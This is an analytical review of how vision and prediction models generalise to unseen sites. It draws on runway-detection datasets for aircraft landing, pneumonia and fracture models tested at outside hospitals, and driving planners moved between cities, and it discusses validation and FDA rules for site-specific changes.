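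The engineers had no test set, since they considered the system unfinished. They took the means and spreads from their validation data and assumed, "for the sake of the example (and optimistically)", that a million new images would give the same values. The validation sets together held about 12,000 images. With that number, the margin would be 0.26, nine times as wide as with a million.

The images would also have to be independent. Balduzzi and colleagues found that errors in most quantities persist for about 3 seconds, or 18 images. A million images would then be equivalent to about 55,000 independent ones, and the margin would be about 0.12. Errors common to every approach at one runway would widen it further.

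The engineers estimated that a million images would take 46 hours of flying with a runway in view to collect, and about six weeks for 20 people to label. At 90 seconds per approach, the flying amounts to roughly 1,850 approaches.

The engineers left one runway out of the calculation because its errors were so biased that they would have skewed the rest of the analysis. They thought the bias was probably due to a lack of training data. Leaving out a site is legitimate if the system will never be used there, but the validation data were supposed to measure performance on arbitrary runways, and the omitted runway is the most informative one for that claim. The remaining guarantee applies to runways where the network happens to work about as well as it does on the ones included.

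The smoothing filter cannot correct such a bias. It assumes that errors average zero, so it removes random jitter but not a constant offset. It performed well in simulated approaches, where the engineers drew a new random error for every image. They report that at the omitted runway, the errors would have shifted the estimated angle of descent up or down for the whole approach.

The engineers classed undetected wrong guidance as a "major" failure when a pilot uses the system as an aid in clear daylight, because the pilot can see the runway and correct the path. They classed the same error as "catastrophic" on an aircraft without a pilot.

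### Holding back 130 airports

Fourteen airports are too few to separate the features all runways share from those peculiar to each. The first *LARD* used Google Earth for its synthetic images and covered only airports with a single runway, although airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial air traffic. *LARD 2.0*, a collection of simulated images by Bougacha and colleagues, covers 260 airports. The researchers started from the 300 busiest and discarded those with poor satellite images. Reserving half of the 260 for testing means that a model must find runways at about 130 airports that were not in its training data.

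The images show what a camera would see from inside an approach cone, the region of space that an aircraft passes through on a normal approach. The cone runs from 6,000 to 280 metres before the threshold, and extends 3 degrees to either side of the runway's centreline and from 1.8 to 5.2 degrees vertically. The researchers also limited the aircraft's attitude, allowing up to 30 degrees of roll at the far end and 10 near the runway. They chose 30 random positions for each runway.

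At an airport with several runways, an aircraft can be inside the cone of one runway and slightly outside the cone of another that is also in view. Bougacha and colleagues labelled a runway as just outside when some measure was between one and two times its limit. They trained one detector only on runways inside the cone and another on both groups. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are higher when a detector finds more runways, draws tighter boxes and raises fewer false alarms.

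| Training data | Score, runways inside the cone | Score, both groups | Runways just outside that the detector found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the cone only | 0.70 | 0.65 | 56% |
| Both groups | 0.63 | 0.69 | 95% |

The detector trained only inside the cone still found more than half of the 8,178 runways just outside it, at airports that were not in its training data. Adding views of runways just outside the cone to the training data raised this to 95% but lowered the score inside the cone from 0.70 to 0.63. Some of that drop comes from the scoring, because the test inside the cone counts any detection of a runway just outside it as a false alarm. Without that penalty, the two detectors scored almost the same, at 0.69 and 0.70.

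Whether the extra detections help depends on the rest of the system. If the detector reports every visible runway, the pilot or the flight plan determines which one to use, as Daedalean proposed after Vero Beach. Reporting only the runway ahead might avoid the confusion, but the detector could then miss the right runway when the aircraft drifts off course.

These scores come only from airports outside the training set. Bougacha and colleagues did not report a score on new views of the training airports, so their results show that detection at new airports is possible but not how much training on images of an airport improves detection there. They could measure this by training a second detector on a set that includes some images of the test airports, then testing both detectors on the remaining images.

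*LARD 2.0* also covers only the first stage of the chain. Under the most lenient of the usual criteria, a box counts as correct if it overlaps the runway by half, and the detector trained inside the cone scored 0.97. Under a stricter criterion of three-quarters overlap, it scored 0.81. Neither amount of overlap is precise enough for a landing. In Daedalean's study, the large errors at unseen runways arose when the network measured the runway's outline, which is the next stage and one that *LARD 2.0* did not test.

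If a future detector passed at all 130 reserved airports, with a pass defined separately for each one, it could still fail at up to 2.3% of airports, by the formula for flawless sites. If it failed at one of the 130, the limit would be 3.6%. Runways at one airport have the same surroundings and often similar markings, so they are not separate trials, and counting 490 runways without a failure would make the limit too low, at about 0.6%.

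This limit requires a random sample, but the 130 airports come from a list of the busiest, which tend to be large and well maintained. Bougacha and colleagues also removed smaller runways with different markings and kept only those with a "piano", the row of white stripes at the threshold. The result would be weak evidence about a strip like Sebastian 10, which is 975 metres long and 23 metres wide, or about the poorly equipped airports for which Airbus wants camera-based landing. An airline that flies only to the busiest airports could use the figure more safely.

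### One runway in five simulators

Bougacha and colleagues rendered the same aircraft positions with five programs. Bing Maps and ArcGIS drape flat satellite photographs over a model of the terrain. Google Earth Studio adds three-dimensional buildings and some trees. X-Plane and Flight Simulator are flight simulators with their own runways and scenery. The runways and viewpoints are nearly the same in each set, so comparing the programs separates the effect of image style from that of place.

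Bougacha and colleagues trained five detectors on images from one program each, five on images from all programs but one, and one on images from all five programs. The detector trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images of unseen airports but badly on images from every other program. The researchers attribute this to overfitting to X-Plane's runway models and textures. The Bing Maps and ArcGIS detectors worked reasonably well on each other's images, as expected, since both sources are satellite photographs. Of the five single-program detectors, the one trained on Google Earth Studio transferred best. Training on all five programs gave the best average result, and leaving any one out lowered it.

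A geographic split alone would have missed the weakness of the X-Plane detector. Tested only on X-Plane images of airports it had not seen in training, it would have appeared able to find runways at new airports, because it had learned what runways look like in X-Plane at any airport. A real aircraft's camera is in effect a sixth source of images. The results suggest that training on images from several programs improves the chance of a good transfer, but *LARD 2.0* has no real images on which to check this, whereas the first *LARD* included some real landing footage.

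Daedalean's network had a median vertical error of 0.5 pixels on synthetic images held out from training, compared with 1.6 on real ones. Some of the difference comes from the labels, which are exact in a simulator and slightly wrong when people draw them. Balduzzi and colleagues warned that the score on synthetic images does not indicate how the system will perform in the real world.

The synthetic images also lack conditions that mattered in Florida, such as the glare on the approaches to Vero Beach and the dim light at dusk, when the aperture and exposure limit of Daedalean's camera made the scene darker than it looked to the pilots. The satellite programs cannot produce clouds or changing weather and have little support for night scenes. The two flight simulators can produce more conditions, but the researchers used only ideal weather so that they could compare all five sources.

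Cleaning the data also removes difficult cases. The researchers rejected images in which the runway markings were missing or badly degraded. Most of these defects probably came from the satellite imagery, but worn paint would look much the same, and a detector has to cope with it on a real approach. A satellite photograph also records a runway at only one moment, so it cannot show whether a detector trained on this year's markings will still work after crews repaint them.

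### One runway in four kinds of light

A network can also be trained and tested on a single runway. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, July 2026), a study from GE Aerospace and the FAA, develops a safety argument for a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft in the middle of the runway after touchdown. The argument is for level A, the most demanding level of aviation assurance, which applies when a failure could be catastrophic.

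The images and networks come from an earlier public project. The images show runway 04 at Grant County International Airport from a camera on the right wing of a Cessna in the X-Plane flight simulator. Software crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose and reduces each image to 128 brightness values, each the average of the brightest pixels in a small block. A small network uses these values to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle it is pointing.

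The developers trained four networks, each on about 45,000 images from a different condition, and a fifth on all the images. The table shows the average squared error on test images from each condition, so lower is better.

| Training images | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
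| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The table covers only one runway, and the daytime networks performed worse at night even though they had been trained on it. The afternoon network's error was 21 times as large at night as in the afternoon. The preprocessing may explain this, because the brightest pixels probably come from white paint in daylight and from lamps at night.

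The combined network did better at night than the network trained only on night images, perhaps because it had four times as much data. It did worse than each daytime network in the conditions that network was trained on, and its error under cloud was more than twice that of the network trained on overcast images. All four conditions were in its training data, so its results show only that one network can handle several conditions it has trained on, although Paul and colleagues describe them as an example of generalisation across conditions. The data would allow a better test, which is to train a network on three conditions and test it on the fourth.

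No one tested the networks on another runway, and the safety argument does not limit the system to the training runway. Under that argument, the system must calculate the aircraft's angle to the runway during approach and landing, but the training images show an aircraft moving along a single runway on the ground. The argument does not use the error figures in the table. Paul and colleagues set out the claims a developer would have to support and leave the evidence for later work.

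Some of those claims bear on new sites. One requires the training data to include every known variation, other than deliberate attacks, that could affect the output under foreseeable operating conditions. The Grant County images cannot meet this requirement if those conditions include other runways. Another concerns a filter that blocks inputs unlike the training data. A strict filter might reject every other runway and confine the system to Grant County, while a loose one would let through runways where nobody has measured the error. Paul and colleagues list how to design such a filter for complex images as an open question.

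The developers accept that the network will sometimes be wrong about an ordinary image, and that no check inside the network can catch this. They therefore use three cameras, each with its own network, and the flight management system raises an alarm when all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row. The alarm would not sound if two networks agreed on the same wrong answer. Networks all trained on one runway could easily do this at another, for example by misjudging the distance to the centreline because the new runway is wider. The developers could test for this by repeating the same manoeuvres on another runway in X-Plane.

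## Medical imaging within and beyond the training hospital

Hospitals use different scanners, compress files differently and admit different patients. These differences leave traces in chest X-rays, and a neural network can learn the traces along with the signs of disease. A model that reads X-rays well at one hospital may therefore not read them well at another.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured how well networks trained at some hospitals perform at others. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, then tested all three on patients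 who were not in the training data. They used the Indiana images only for testing, so Indiana was a new site for all three networks.

Each network's score was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the network rates a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect network scores 1.

| Training images | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested at Indiana |
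|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH network lost 0.055 at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai network lost 0.085 at NIH. Their losses at Indiana could be due to chance, partly because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.

The highest score in the table, 0.931, is misleading. The network trained on both hospitals got this score on their combined X-rays, but scored only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai and 0.733 on those from NIH. The combined score was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at NIH. About 91% of the pneumonia images in the combined set came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images came from NIH. Predicting pneumonia for every Mount Sinai image and none of the NIH images would therefore give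 an AUC of about 0.86, the average of these two shares. Zech and colleagues confirmed this by ignoring the X-rays and ranking each patient by how common pneumonia was at the hospital, which gave an AUC of 0.861.

### How a hospital marker becomes a shortcut

During training, a network can learn to use any feature of the images that reduces its error on the labels. Signs of pneumonia are faint, and experts disagree about them. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test in which seven radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays and all agreed on only 52. The hospital of origin is far easier to recognise. When a third of one hospital's images have the pneumonia label and only about one in eighty of the other's do, a network can remove much of its error by raising its score for any image that looks like it came from the first hospital.

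Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One strong cue was the metal token that technicians place at the edge of the X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. Cropping out the token would not have prevented this, because when NIH images were divided into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

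This shows that a network can recognise the hospital, but not that the pneumonia networks used the hospital's identity in their predictions. To test that, the researchers drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and trained a new network on each set. In every set 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how those cases were divided between the hospitals. The third column below is the AUC that the hospital's identity alone would give, calculated from that division.

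| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Hospital identity alone | Network, new patients from both | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the training hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network did as well in Indiana as at those hospitals. As the difference in rates grew, its scores rose at the training hospitals and fell in Indiana. The fall in Indiana could be chance, since with 39 cases the margin of error is about 0.09 either way, but the gap between the training hospitals and Indiana is too large to be chance.

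This is an unusually clear example of brittle overfitting. The researchers strengthened a single incidental cue while keeping the scanners, labelling rules and type of network the same, and the gap widened as the cue grew stronger. The ordinary test set did not reveal the problem because its patients, though new, came from the training hospitals. The shortcut did not help at those hospitals either. Every patient at Mount Sinai has the same hospital marker, so recognising it cannot help a doctor there decide which patient is ill, whereas a driving model that remembers a junction drives through it better. At each hospital, the network trained on both did about as well as the one trained there alone.

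Pooled training was not harmful in itself. The network trained on pooled data also had the highest score in Indiana, although the margins of error overlap. The harm would have come from expecting its score of 0.931 to hold at a new hospital.

### Shortcuts inside one hospital

A network trained and used at a single hospital can still learn a shortcut. Zech and colleagues found that a network could correctly identify whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays in a Mount Sinai test set came from the wards or the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards than in the emergency department (41.1% against 32.8%), so the type of scanner helped predict the diagnosis.

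Zech and colleagues did not show that their pneumonia networks exploited this difference, but a hip fracture study described by Van Calster and colleagues did find such an effect. A model trained on 17,587 hip X-rays had an AUC of 0.78 on a random test set. When the researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on the scanner and on how urgently the doctor had ordered the scan, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. Most of the model's apparent ability to detect fractures came from information about patients and hospital routine.

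A model that relies on which scanner took the image could keep its score at its own hospital for years, since sicker patients would keep going to the same scanner. It would fail when the hospital replaced the machine. Even before then, it would be least useful for unexpected findings, such as a fracture on a routine scan, when doctors need it most.

Some shortcuts that models learn work at every hospital. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. According to *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (2026), 80% of the pneumothorax cases in one widely used public dataset already had a tube in place. A model that detects tubes would score well at any hospital that treats the condition in the usual way, but it would miss untreated patients. Testing it at another hospital would not expose this problem, so it would need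 to be tested on pneumothorax patients without tubes.

### Results at outside hospitals since 2018

Most later models also lose performance at new hospitals, but usually not much. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, searched for studies from 2022 to 2025 that tested the same diagnostic model on CT or MRI scans from both its own hospital and an outside one. Only six of 342 records qualified, and the median fall in AUC was about 0.03. They also cite an earlier review of 86 algorithms, in which 81% did worse on outside data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10.

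An AUC does not say how many patients a model misses or wrongly flags. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients that the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it leaves alone. Suleman and colleagues report that specificity fell by up to 24 percentage points at outside hospitals while sensitivity stayed above 85% in most cases. Their table supports this only in part. It gives both figures for four studies:

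| Task | Sensitivity, own hospital → outside | Specificity, own hospital → outside |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 or influenza on chest CT | 87.9% → 83.4% | 87.2% → 91.2% |
| Prostate cancer on MRI | 96% → 95% | 68% → 67% |
| Nasopharynx MRI | 79.5% → 74.3% | 91% → 92.8% |
| Neck fractures on CT | 85% → 86% | 94% → 70% |

The 24-point drop in specificity comes from the neck-fracture study alone, and specificity rose in two of the other three studies. Sensitivity stayed above 85% in two of the four. The neck-fracture study was small, with 50 fracture patients and 50 others. If the 70% specificity was measured on the 50 patients without fractures, its margin of error is about 13 points either way. The outside patients were older people with injuries, so the patient population differed as well as the hospital, and age-related changes in the spine may look more like fractures. The study shows how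 far specificity can move, but a drop this large is not typical.

*Generalizability of deep learning models for dental image analysis* (Krois, Garcia Cantu and colleagues, 2021) traces a model's poorer performance at a new site mainly to differences in patients' dental work. The model was trained on 500 X-rays from Berlin to mark infections at the roots of teeth. It found 48% of the infected area in new Berlin patients and 22% in patients from Lucknow in India. The Indian images were brighter and had more contrast, but altering the Berlin training images to match did not help. Most Berlin patients had root-canal fillings, and in Lucknow the model found about twice as much of the infected area on X-rays with fillings and other dental work as on those without. It had probably learned to look near the fillings. Replacing the Berlin training images with Lucknow ones raised the Lucknow score on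 a combined measure from 32.7 to 46.1 out of 100, and lowered the Berlin score only from 54.1 to 50.9. Training on patients with little dental work therefore produced a model that could still read the X-rays of patients with a lot, which was not true the other way round.

Other models stay accurate at new hospitals. In *Screening and diagnosis of cardiovascular disease*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on heart MRI scans from 7,900 people at one Beijing hospital. Its AUC for separating diseased from healthy hearts was 0.986 there and 0.990 on 1,819 people from seven other Chinese hospitals. Maps of the regions that influenced the model mostly highlighted the heart chamber that the disease affects. The large training set and the disease's effect on the shape and motion of the heart may explain why the model stayed accurate, but this result alone does not show which factor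 mattered.

*A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026) found that 40 of 213 studies tested their models on outside data. Most of the 40 used another public benchmark, for example training on the 2020 edition of a dataset and testing on the 2021 edition. Tests on patients from several independent hospitals were rare.

### One threshold at two hospitals

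A model gives each scan a score, and the manufacturer sets a threshold above which the system alerts the radiologist. The same threshold can work well at one hospital and badly at another. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) cites a chest X-ray model whose specificity at a fixed threshold ranged from 57% to 100% across five datasets.

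Suppose hospitals A and B each scan 1,000 patients a year, 50 of whom have a neck fracture, and the model performs at A as it did on its home data and at B as it did on the older patients.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Fractures flagged, out of 50 | 42 or 43 | 43 |
| False alarms, out of 950 healthy patients | 57 | 285 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 43% | 13% |

Radiologists at B would get five times as many false alarms for the same number of fractures found, and might well start ignoring them.

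Hospital B could raise its threshold, but whether that helps depends on why false alarms rose. If a scanner setting, for instance, raised all scores at B equally, a higher threshold would restore the original performance. But the share of fractures above the threshold hardly changed at B, so apparently only the healthy patients' scores rose. If each group's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, the figures imply that healthy patients score about one standard deviation higher at B than at A, while fracture patients score about the same. Raising the threshold enough to bring specificity back to 94% would then cut sensitivity from 86% to about 52%. A new threshold can reduce either missed fractures or false alarms, but reducing both would require a better model.

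Hospitals also differ in how common a disease is. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of ovarian tumours in which 26% were malignant at specialist cancer centres and 10% at other centres. Even if a model had the same sensitivity and specificity everywhere, its alarms would be less likely to be right at a general hospital. They think a change of place is more likely to affect a model's risk estimates than its ranking of patients. For one model that predicts deaths from COVID-19, they report that its ranking score in a new group of patients would probably lie between 0.63 and 0.87, but the number of deaths could be anywhere from a quarter of what it predicted to almost double.

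### Local, pooled and fine-tuned models

If an outside model does poorly, a hospital can train its own, join other hospitals in training a shared one, or fine-tune the outside model on local data. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* (2025), a study of three Dutch hospitals, directly compares local and pooled training, although it used patient records rather than images. It reports AUCs for a shared model trained on data from the Maasstad and OLVG hospitals.

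| Tested at | Own model | Shared model | Models from one other hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maasstad | 0.709 | 0.709 | 0.705 and 0.692 |
| OLVG | 0.740 | 0.740 | 0.689 and 0.710 |
| Amsterdam UMC (outside the pool) | 0.765 | 0.711 | 0.697 and 0.705 |

Sharing neither helped nor hurt the two hospitals in the pool. Amsterdam UMC, which did not contribute, would have done better with its own model than with any imported one, though the shared model was the best of the imported models. The differences are a few hundredths, and repeated runs vary by one or two hundredths, so only the larger differences mean much.

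Training on pooled data from several centres can preserve a model's ranking of patients but make its threshold less suitable for new sites. *ActiTect* (2026) describes a model that screens for a sleep disorder from wrist-sensor data. At unseen centres, the multi-centre version ranked patients about as well as a single-centre version, but its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity at the chosen threshold) was slightly lower. A hospital that adopts a pooled model should therefore check the threshold even if the published AUC is excellent.

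Fine-tuning on a small amount of local data can reduce a model's error at a new hospital. *Attention-guided deep learning for gestational age prediction using fetal brain MRI* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained at Stanford to estimate the age of a fetus from brain scans. Its average error was about 7 days at Stanford and between 9 and 16 days at four other hospitals. Fine-tuning on a fifth of each hospital's scans reduced the error on the remaining scans by between 0.7 and 4.1 days, but the model still did worse at every outside hospital than at Stanford.

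Holding back scans to test a fine-tuned model is difficult when a hospital has few. *Leveraging Large-Scale Public Data for Artificial Intelligence-Driven Chest X-Ray Analysis and Diagnosis* (2026) used 3,031 X-rays from the researchers' own hospital, each from a different patient. The researchers divided the scans into ten parts, fine-tuned on nine and tested on the tenth, repeating this until every part had been used for testing. The scans date from 2017 to 2019, and each test part covers the same years as the other nine, so the method does not show whether the model will keep working on later patients.

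### The argument over which test matters

Many medical journals ask researchers to show results from an outside hospital. Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) argue in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning* that this demand often produces systems that are mediocre at every hospital instead of good at some. In their hypothetical example, a hospital builds a model to predict which patients will catch a contagious bowel infection. The model works there but fails at a partner hospital that lacks the first one's policy of restricting antibiotics. They see no reason for the first hospital to stop using the model as long as it keeps working on that hospital's later patients, a property they call temporal generalisability.

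*External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* adds that researchers usually pick outside datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the places where the model will be used. It also points out that a model's benefit depends on what staff do with its output, which an archive of old scans cannot show. It proposes replacing external validation with recurring local tests. A hospital would first run the model on past patients, then in silent mode, recording its predictions without showing them to doctors. Staff would compare the predictions with the eventual diagnoses and could use the same data for fine-tuning.

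Both arguments are strongest for models that use hospital records, as their proponents say. Futoma and colleagues accept that a model might work everywhere in imaging, where disease looks much the same from place to place, though they cite the pneumonia study as a warning. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* bases its case for local testing mainly on models whose inputs reflect how a hospital operates. But X-rays also reflect this, through the token in the corner, the scanner model and the colour scheme, none of which would appear in a list of the model's inputs. The concession for imaging therefore holds only if developers have checked that their model ignores such traces.

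*From bedside to bench* (2026) maintains that external validation is essential for any tool used beyond the site where it was developed, and that researchers must repeat it as patients and care change. For a tool that one hospital will use alone, *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (2026) recommends tests on that hospital's later patients, followed by a silent trial. It calls for external tests when a tool will be used at other sites.

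That seems the right rule for deciding whether a hospital may use a model, but it leaves out what an outside test can reveal about the model. A local test at Mount Sinai would have shown the pooled network's true score there, 0.805, because hospital identity is useless for prediction within one hospital. It would not have exposed a network that relied on the difference between ward and emergency scanners, because that difference was just as informative among next month's patients. A test at a hospital with one type of scanner probably would have. An outside test can therefore expose a weakness that matters at the training hospital, just as a test at the thirteenth airport can for the landing system.

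### Hospitals without data or staff

A hospital needs enough patients to test a system locally. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a test needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller group, usually the ill patients. A hospital with 50 neck fractures a year would need two to four years to collect that many. Even a large archive may contain too few cases, as with Indiana's 3,807 X-rays, which include 39 cases of pneumonia.

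False alarms are much quicker to measure. The same hospital scans 950 patients a year without a fracture, and 300 of them, about four months' worth, are enough to estimate a false-alarm rate of 30% to within about 5 percentage points. A small hospital can therefore find out fairly soon whether a model will raise more false alarms than its radiologists can handle, but not whether the model misses fractures. It depends on results from other hospitals for that, so replacing external validation altogether would hurt small hospitals most.

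Silent mode also requires staff to match each prediction to a final diagnosis, and a hospital without a data team may have nobody to do it. Kelly and colleagues suggest that each healthcare provider assemble its own test set and use it to compare competing products, which is sensible for a large provider but unrealistic for a rural clinic. Mitchell, Dee and Celi (2021), in *Generalisability through local validation*, warn that repeatedly leaving data-poor regions out of training data may deepen health inequality. The Lucknow result is an example, because a clinic there that bought the Berlin model without testing it would have had a tool that overlooked most of each infection.

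Small hospitals can share some of the work of testing and training models. Futoma and colleagues suggest that a model may transfer to a nearby hospital of the same kind with similar practices, so one test might serve several such hospitals if they first compare their scanners and patients. Hospitals can also train a model together without sharing scans through swarm learning, in which each hospital trains on its own data and exchanges only the model's weights with the others. *Swarm learning with weak supervision enables automatic breast cancer detection* (2025) reports that a breast MRI model trained this way had an AUC of 0.770 at an outside hospital in Aachen, compared with 0.742 for the same model trained on centrally collected data. This difference is about as large as the variation between training runs, so swarm learning probably doesn't reduce accuracy, but it may not improve it either.

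### US rules on changing a device for one hospital

Moving a threshold or fine-tuning a model changes a medical device. In the United States, a manufacturer must normally make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Repeating this for every hospital would make local adaptation impractical. A 2022 law lets a manufacturer describe planned changes when it first applies for authorisation and, if the FDA accepts the plan, make them later without a new submission. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) gives the FDA's non-binding guidance on how this applies to devices that use AI.

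The three parts of a plan describe the changes, set out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, with pass marks fixed in advance, and weigh their benefits and risks. The plan can cover changes made by people or automatically by software. According to Healthcare Dive, the FDA wants manufacturers to state whether a change will be the same on every device or will vary with the characteristics of a clinical site or patient. A manufacturer may therefore adapt a device to one hospital if it has planned to do so. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), only changes that follow the plan are exempt from new submissions, and the guidance also explains when a change still requires one.

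For the neck-fracture model, a manufacturer might ask for permission to move the threshold within a stated range at each hospital. The plan would specify how many consecutive local scans the manufacturer must collect, what sensitivity and specificity the new threshold must reach on them, and when the manufacturer must restore the old one. Such a plan would not cover a hospital that adjusted the threshold on its own, because the guidance is written for manufacturers.

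The FDA also recommends that test data be independent of the training and tuning data, and that they generally come from several sites that supplied none of those data. That suits a model meant for the whole country, but a threshold for one hospital needs a test at that hospital, with some local scans used to choose the threshold and others to check it. Because the recommendation says "generally", a manufacturer could test locally but would have to justify doing so in the plan. The sensible course is to keep both kinds of test, using the outside hospitals to check that the model has not learned a local shortcut during fine-tuning and the local scans to check the false-alarm rate.

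The guidance also prevents a long series of small local changes from becoming the standard for the next product. Many manufacturers get a device authorised by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, they must compare the new device with the version the FDA originally authorised, not with one the manufacturer has since modified.

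A plan of this kind moves much of the work from the hospital to the manufacturer, which helps a clinic that has scans but no data team, but it does not provide more fractures to test on. For a hospital with 50 fractures a year, the plan would have to allow the manufacturer either to rely on a sensitivity measured elsewhere or to combine cases from several hospitals with similar scanners and patients.

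## Site diversity, fine-tuning and adaptation compared

Developers who want a driving model to work in a new city have four main options. They can collect more data in the cities the model already knows, collect data in more cities, fine-tune the model on labelled data from the new city, or let it adjust its weights as it drives there. Researchers have tried all four on public recordings, mostly from nuScenes and the larger nuPlan, which covers Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. Moving a model between Boston and Singapore is a hard test because the two cities drive on opposite sides of the road.

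### More data or more places

Further drives through the same streets add examples of other weather and traffic, which helps a service that stays there. But they add few new road layouts, so the model can keep lowering its training error by memorising the familiar ones in more detail. With data from more sites, memorising each layout lowers the error less. A particular building helps predict the road at only one junction, whereas kerbs and lane markings help at all of them, so the weights come to depend more on features that sites share.

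In the mapping experiment by Lilja and colleagues, a few images from new streets helped more than many extra frames from the same drives.

Jaiswal (2026), in *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*, tested the idea on whole cities. The model receives the positions, speeds and headings of a car and its 20 nearest neighbours over 50 time steps. It encodes the first 30 steps as a list of numbers and predicts the encoding of the other 20. The prediction error is called the "surprise score". The test set was 24,988 Argoverse 2 scenarios from Miami and Austin.

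A model trained on 63,000 nuPlan scenarios had an average surprise of 0.273. A model trained on the same number of scenarios from both nuPlan and Argoverse 2 had an average surprise of 0.228, which is 16.5% lower. Both figures are averages of three training runs. Increasing the mixed data to 263,000 scenarios did not reduce average surprise further (0.236).

These results provide little evidence about unseen cities, because the mixed data included Miami and Austin. About three quarters of the pool came from Argoverse 2, so the mixed model had trained on roughly 48,000 scenarios from the test cities, and the nuPlan model on none. The 16.5% therefore includes the benefit of site-specific training. A model trained on 200,000 Argoverse 2 scenarios alone did worse than the mixed one (0.264). This is only weak evidence that variety helps even at known sites, because the Argoverse 2 model was trained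 in a single run that became unstable.

The surprise score is also an awkward measure for comparing models, because each model's error is measured in its own encoding. A model that encodes all scenes alike would score well without having learned much. A better experiment would train one model on 63,000 scenarios from a single city and another on 63,000 from four cities, then compare their driving in a fifth city.

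Developers can also train one part of a system on many sites and another part on a single site. Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz*, attached a small steering network to a large vision-language model with fixed weights, and trained the steering network in one simulated town. The car completed 94.0% of its routes' length there, and 84.3% and 94.4% in two towns new to the steering network. Its driving score, which also penalises infractions, fell from 32.9 in the training town to 23.2 and 28.3 in the other two. The large model had trained on every town, so the experiment does not show how the whole system would do in a new one.

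### Substitutes for labelled data from the new city

Recording human driving in a new city is expensive, but a lane map is often already available. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues used the map to train a planner in simulation (*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, 2026).

The planner first learned to imitate human drivers in Boston. It was then trained in a simulator built from lane maps of Singapore, speed limits and a rough estimate of traffic density, where every vehicle ran a copy of the planner. The planner gained a point for reaching its goal and lost three quarters of a point for a collision or for leaving the road. A further penalty kept it close to the Boston version, so that it would still drive like a person.

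On 800 recorded nine-second scenarios from Singapore, the original Boston planner reached its goal 42% of the time. A planner trained to imitate 3,200 scenarios of Singapore driving reached it 55% of the time, and the one that had practised on the Singapore map did so 87% to 94% of the time, depending on when training stopped. Failures that involved leaving the road fell from 36.0% to 0.9% of attempts. Practice on Boston roads with the same rewards helped far less in Singapore, so most of the gain was specific to the city.

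The planner was tested on the same Singapore road network where it had practised, because all the nuPlan scenarios from Singapore come from one district, One-North. Wang and colleagues therefore could not test it in another district of the city, and their main results do not cover a return to Boston. The simulator also gives the planner the exact positions of lanes and vehicles, so the method can teach driving behaviour such as keeping left, but it cannot train a camera system to recognise unfamiliar kerbs.

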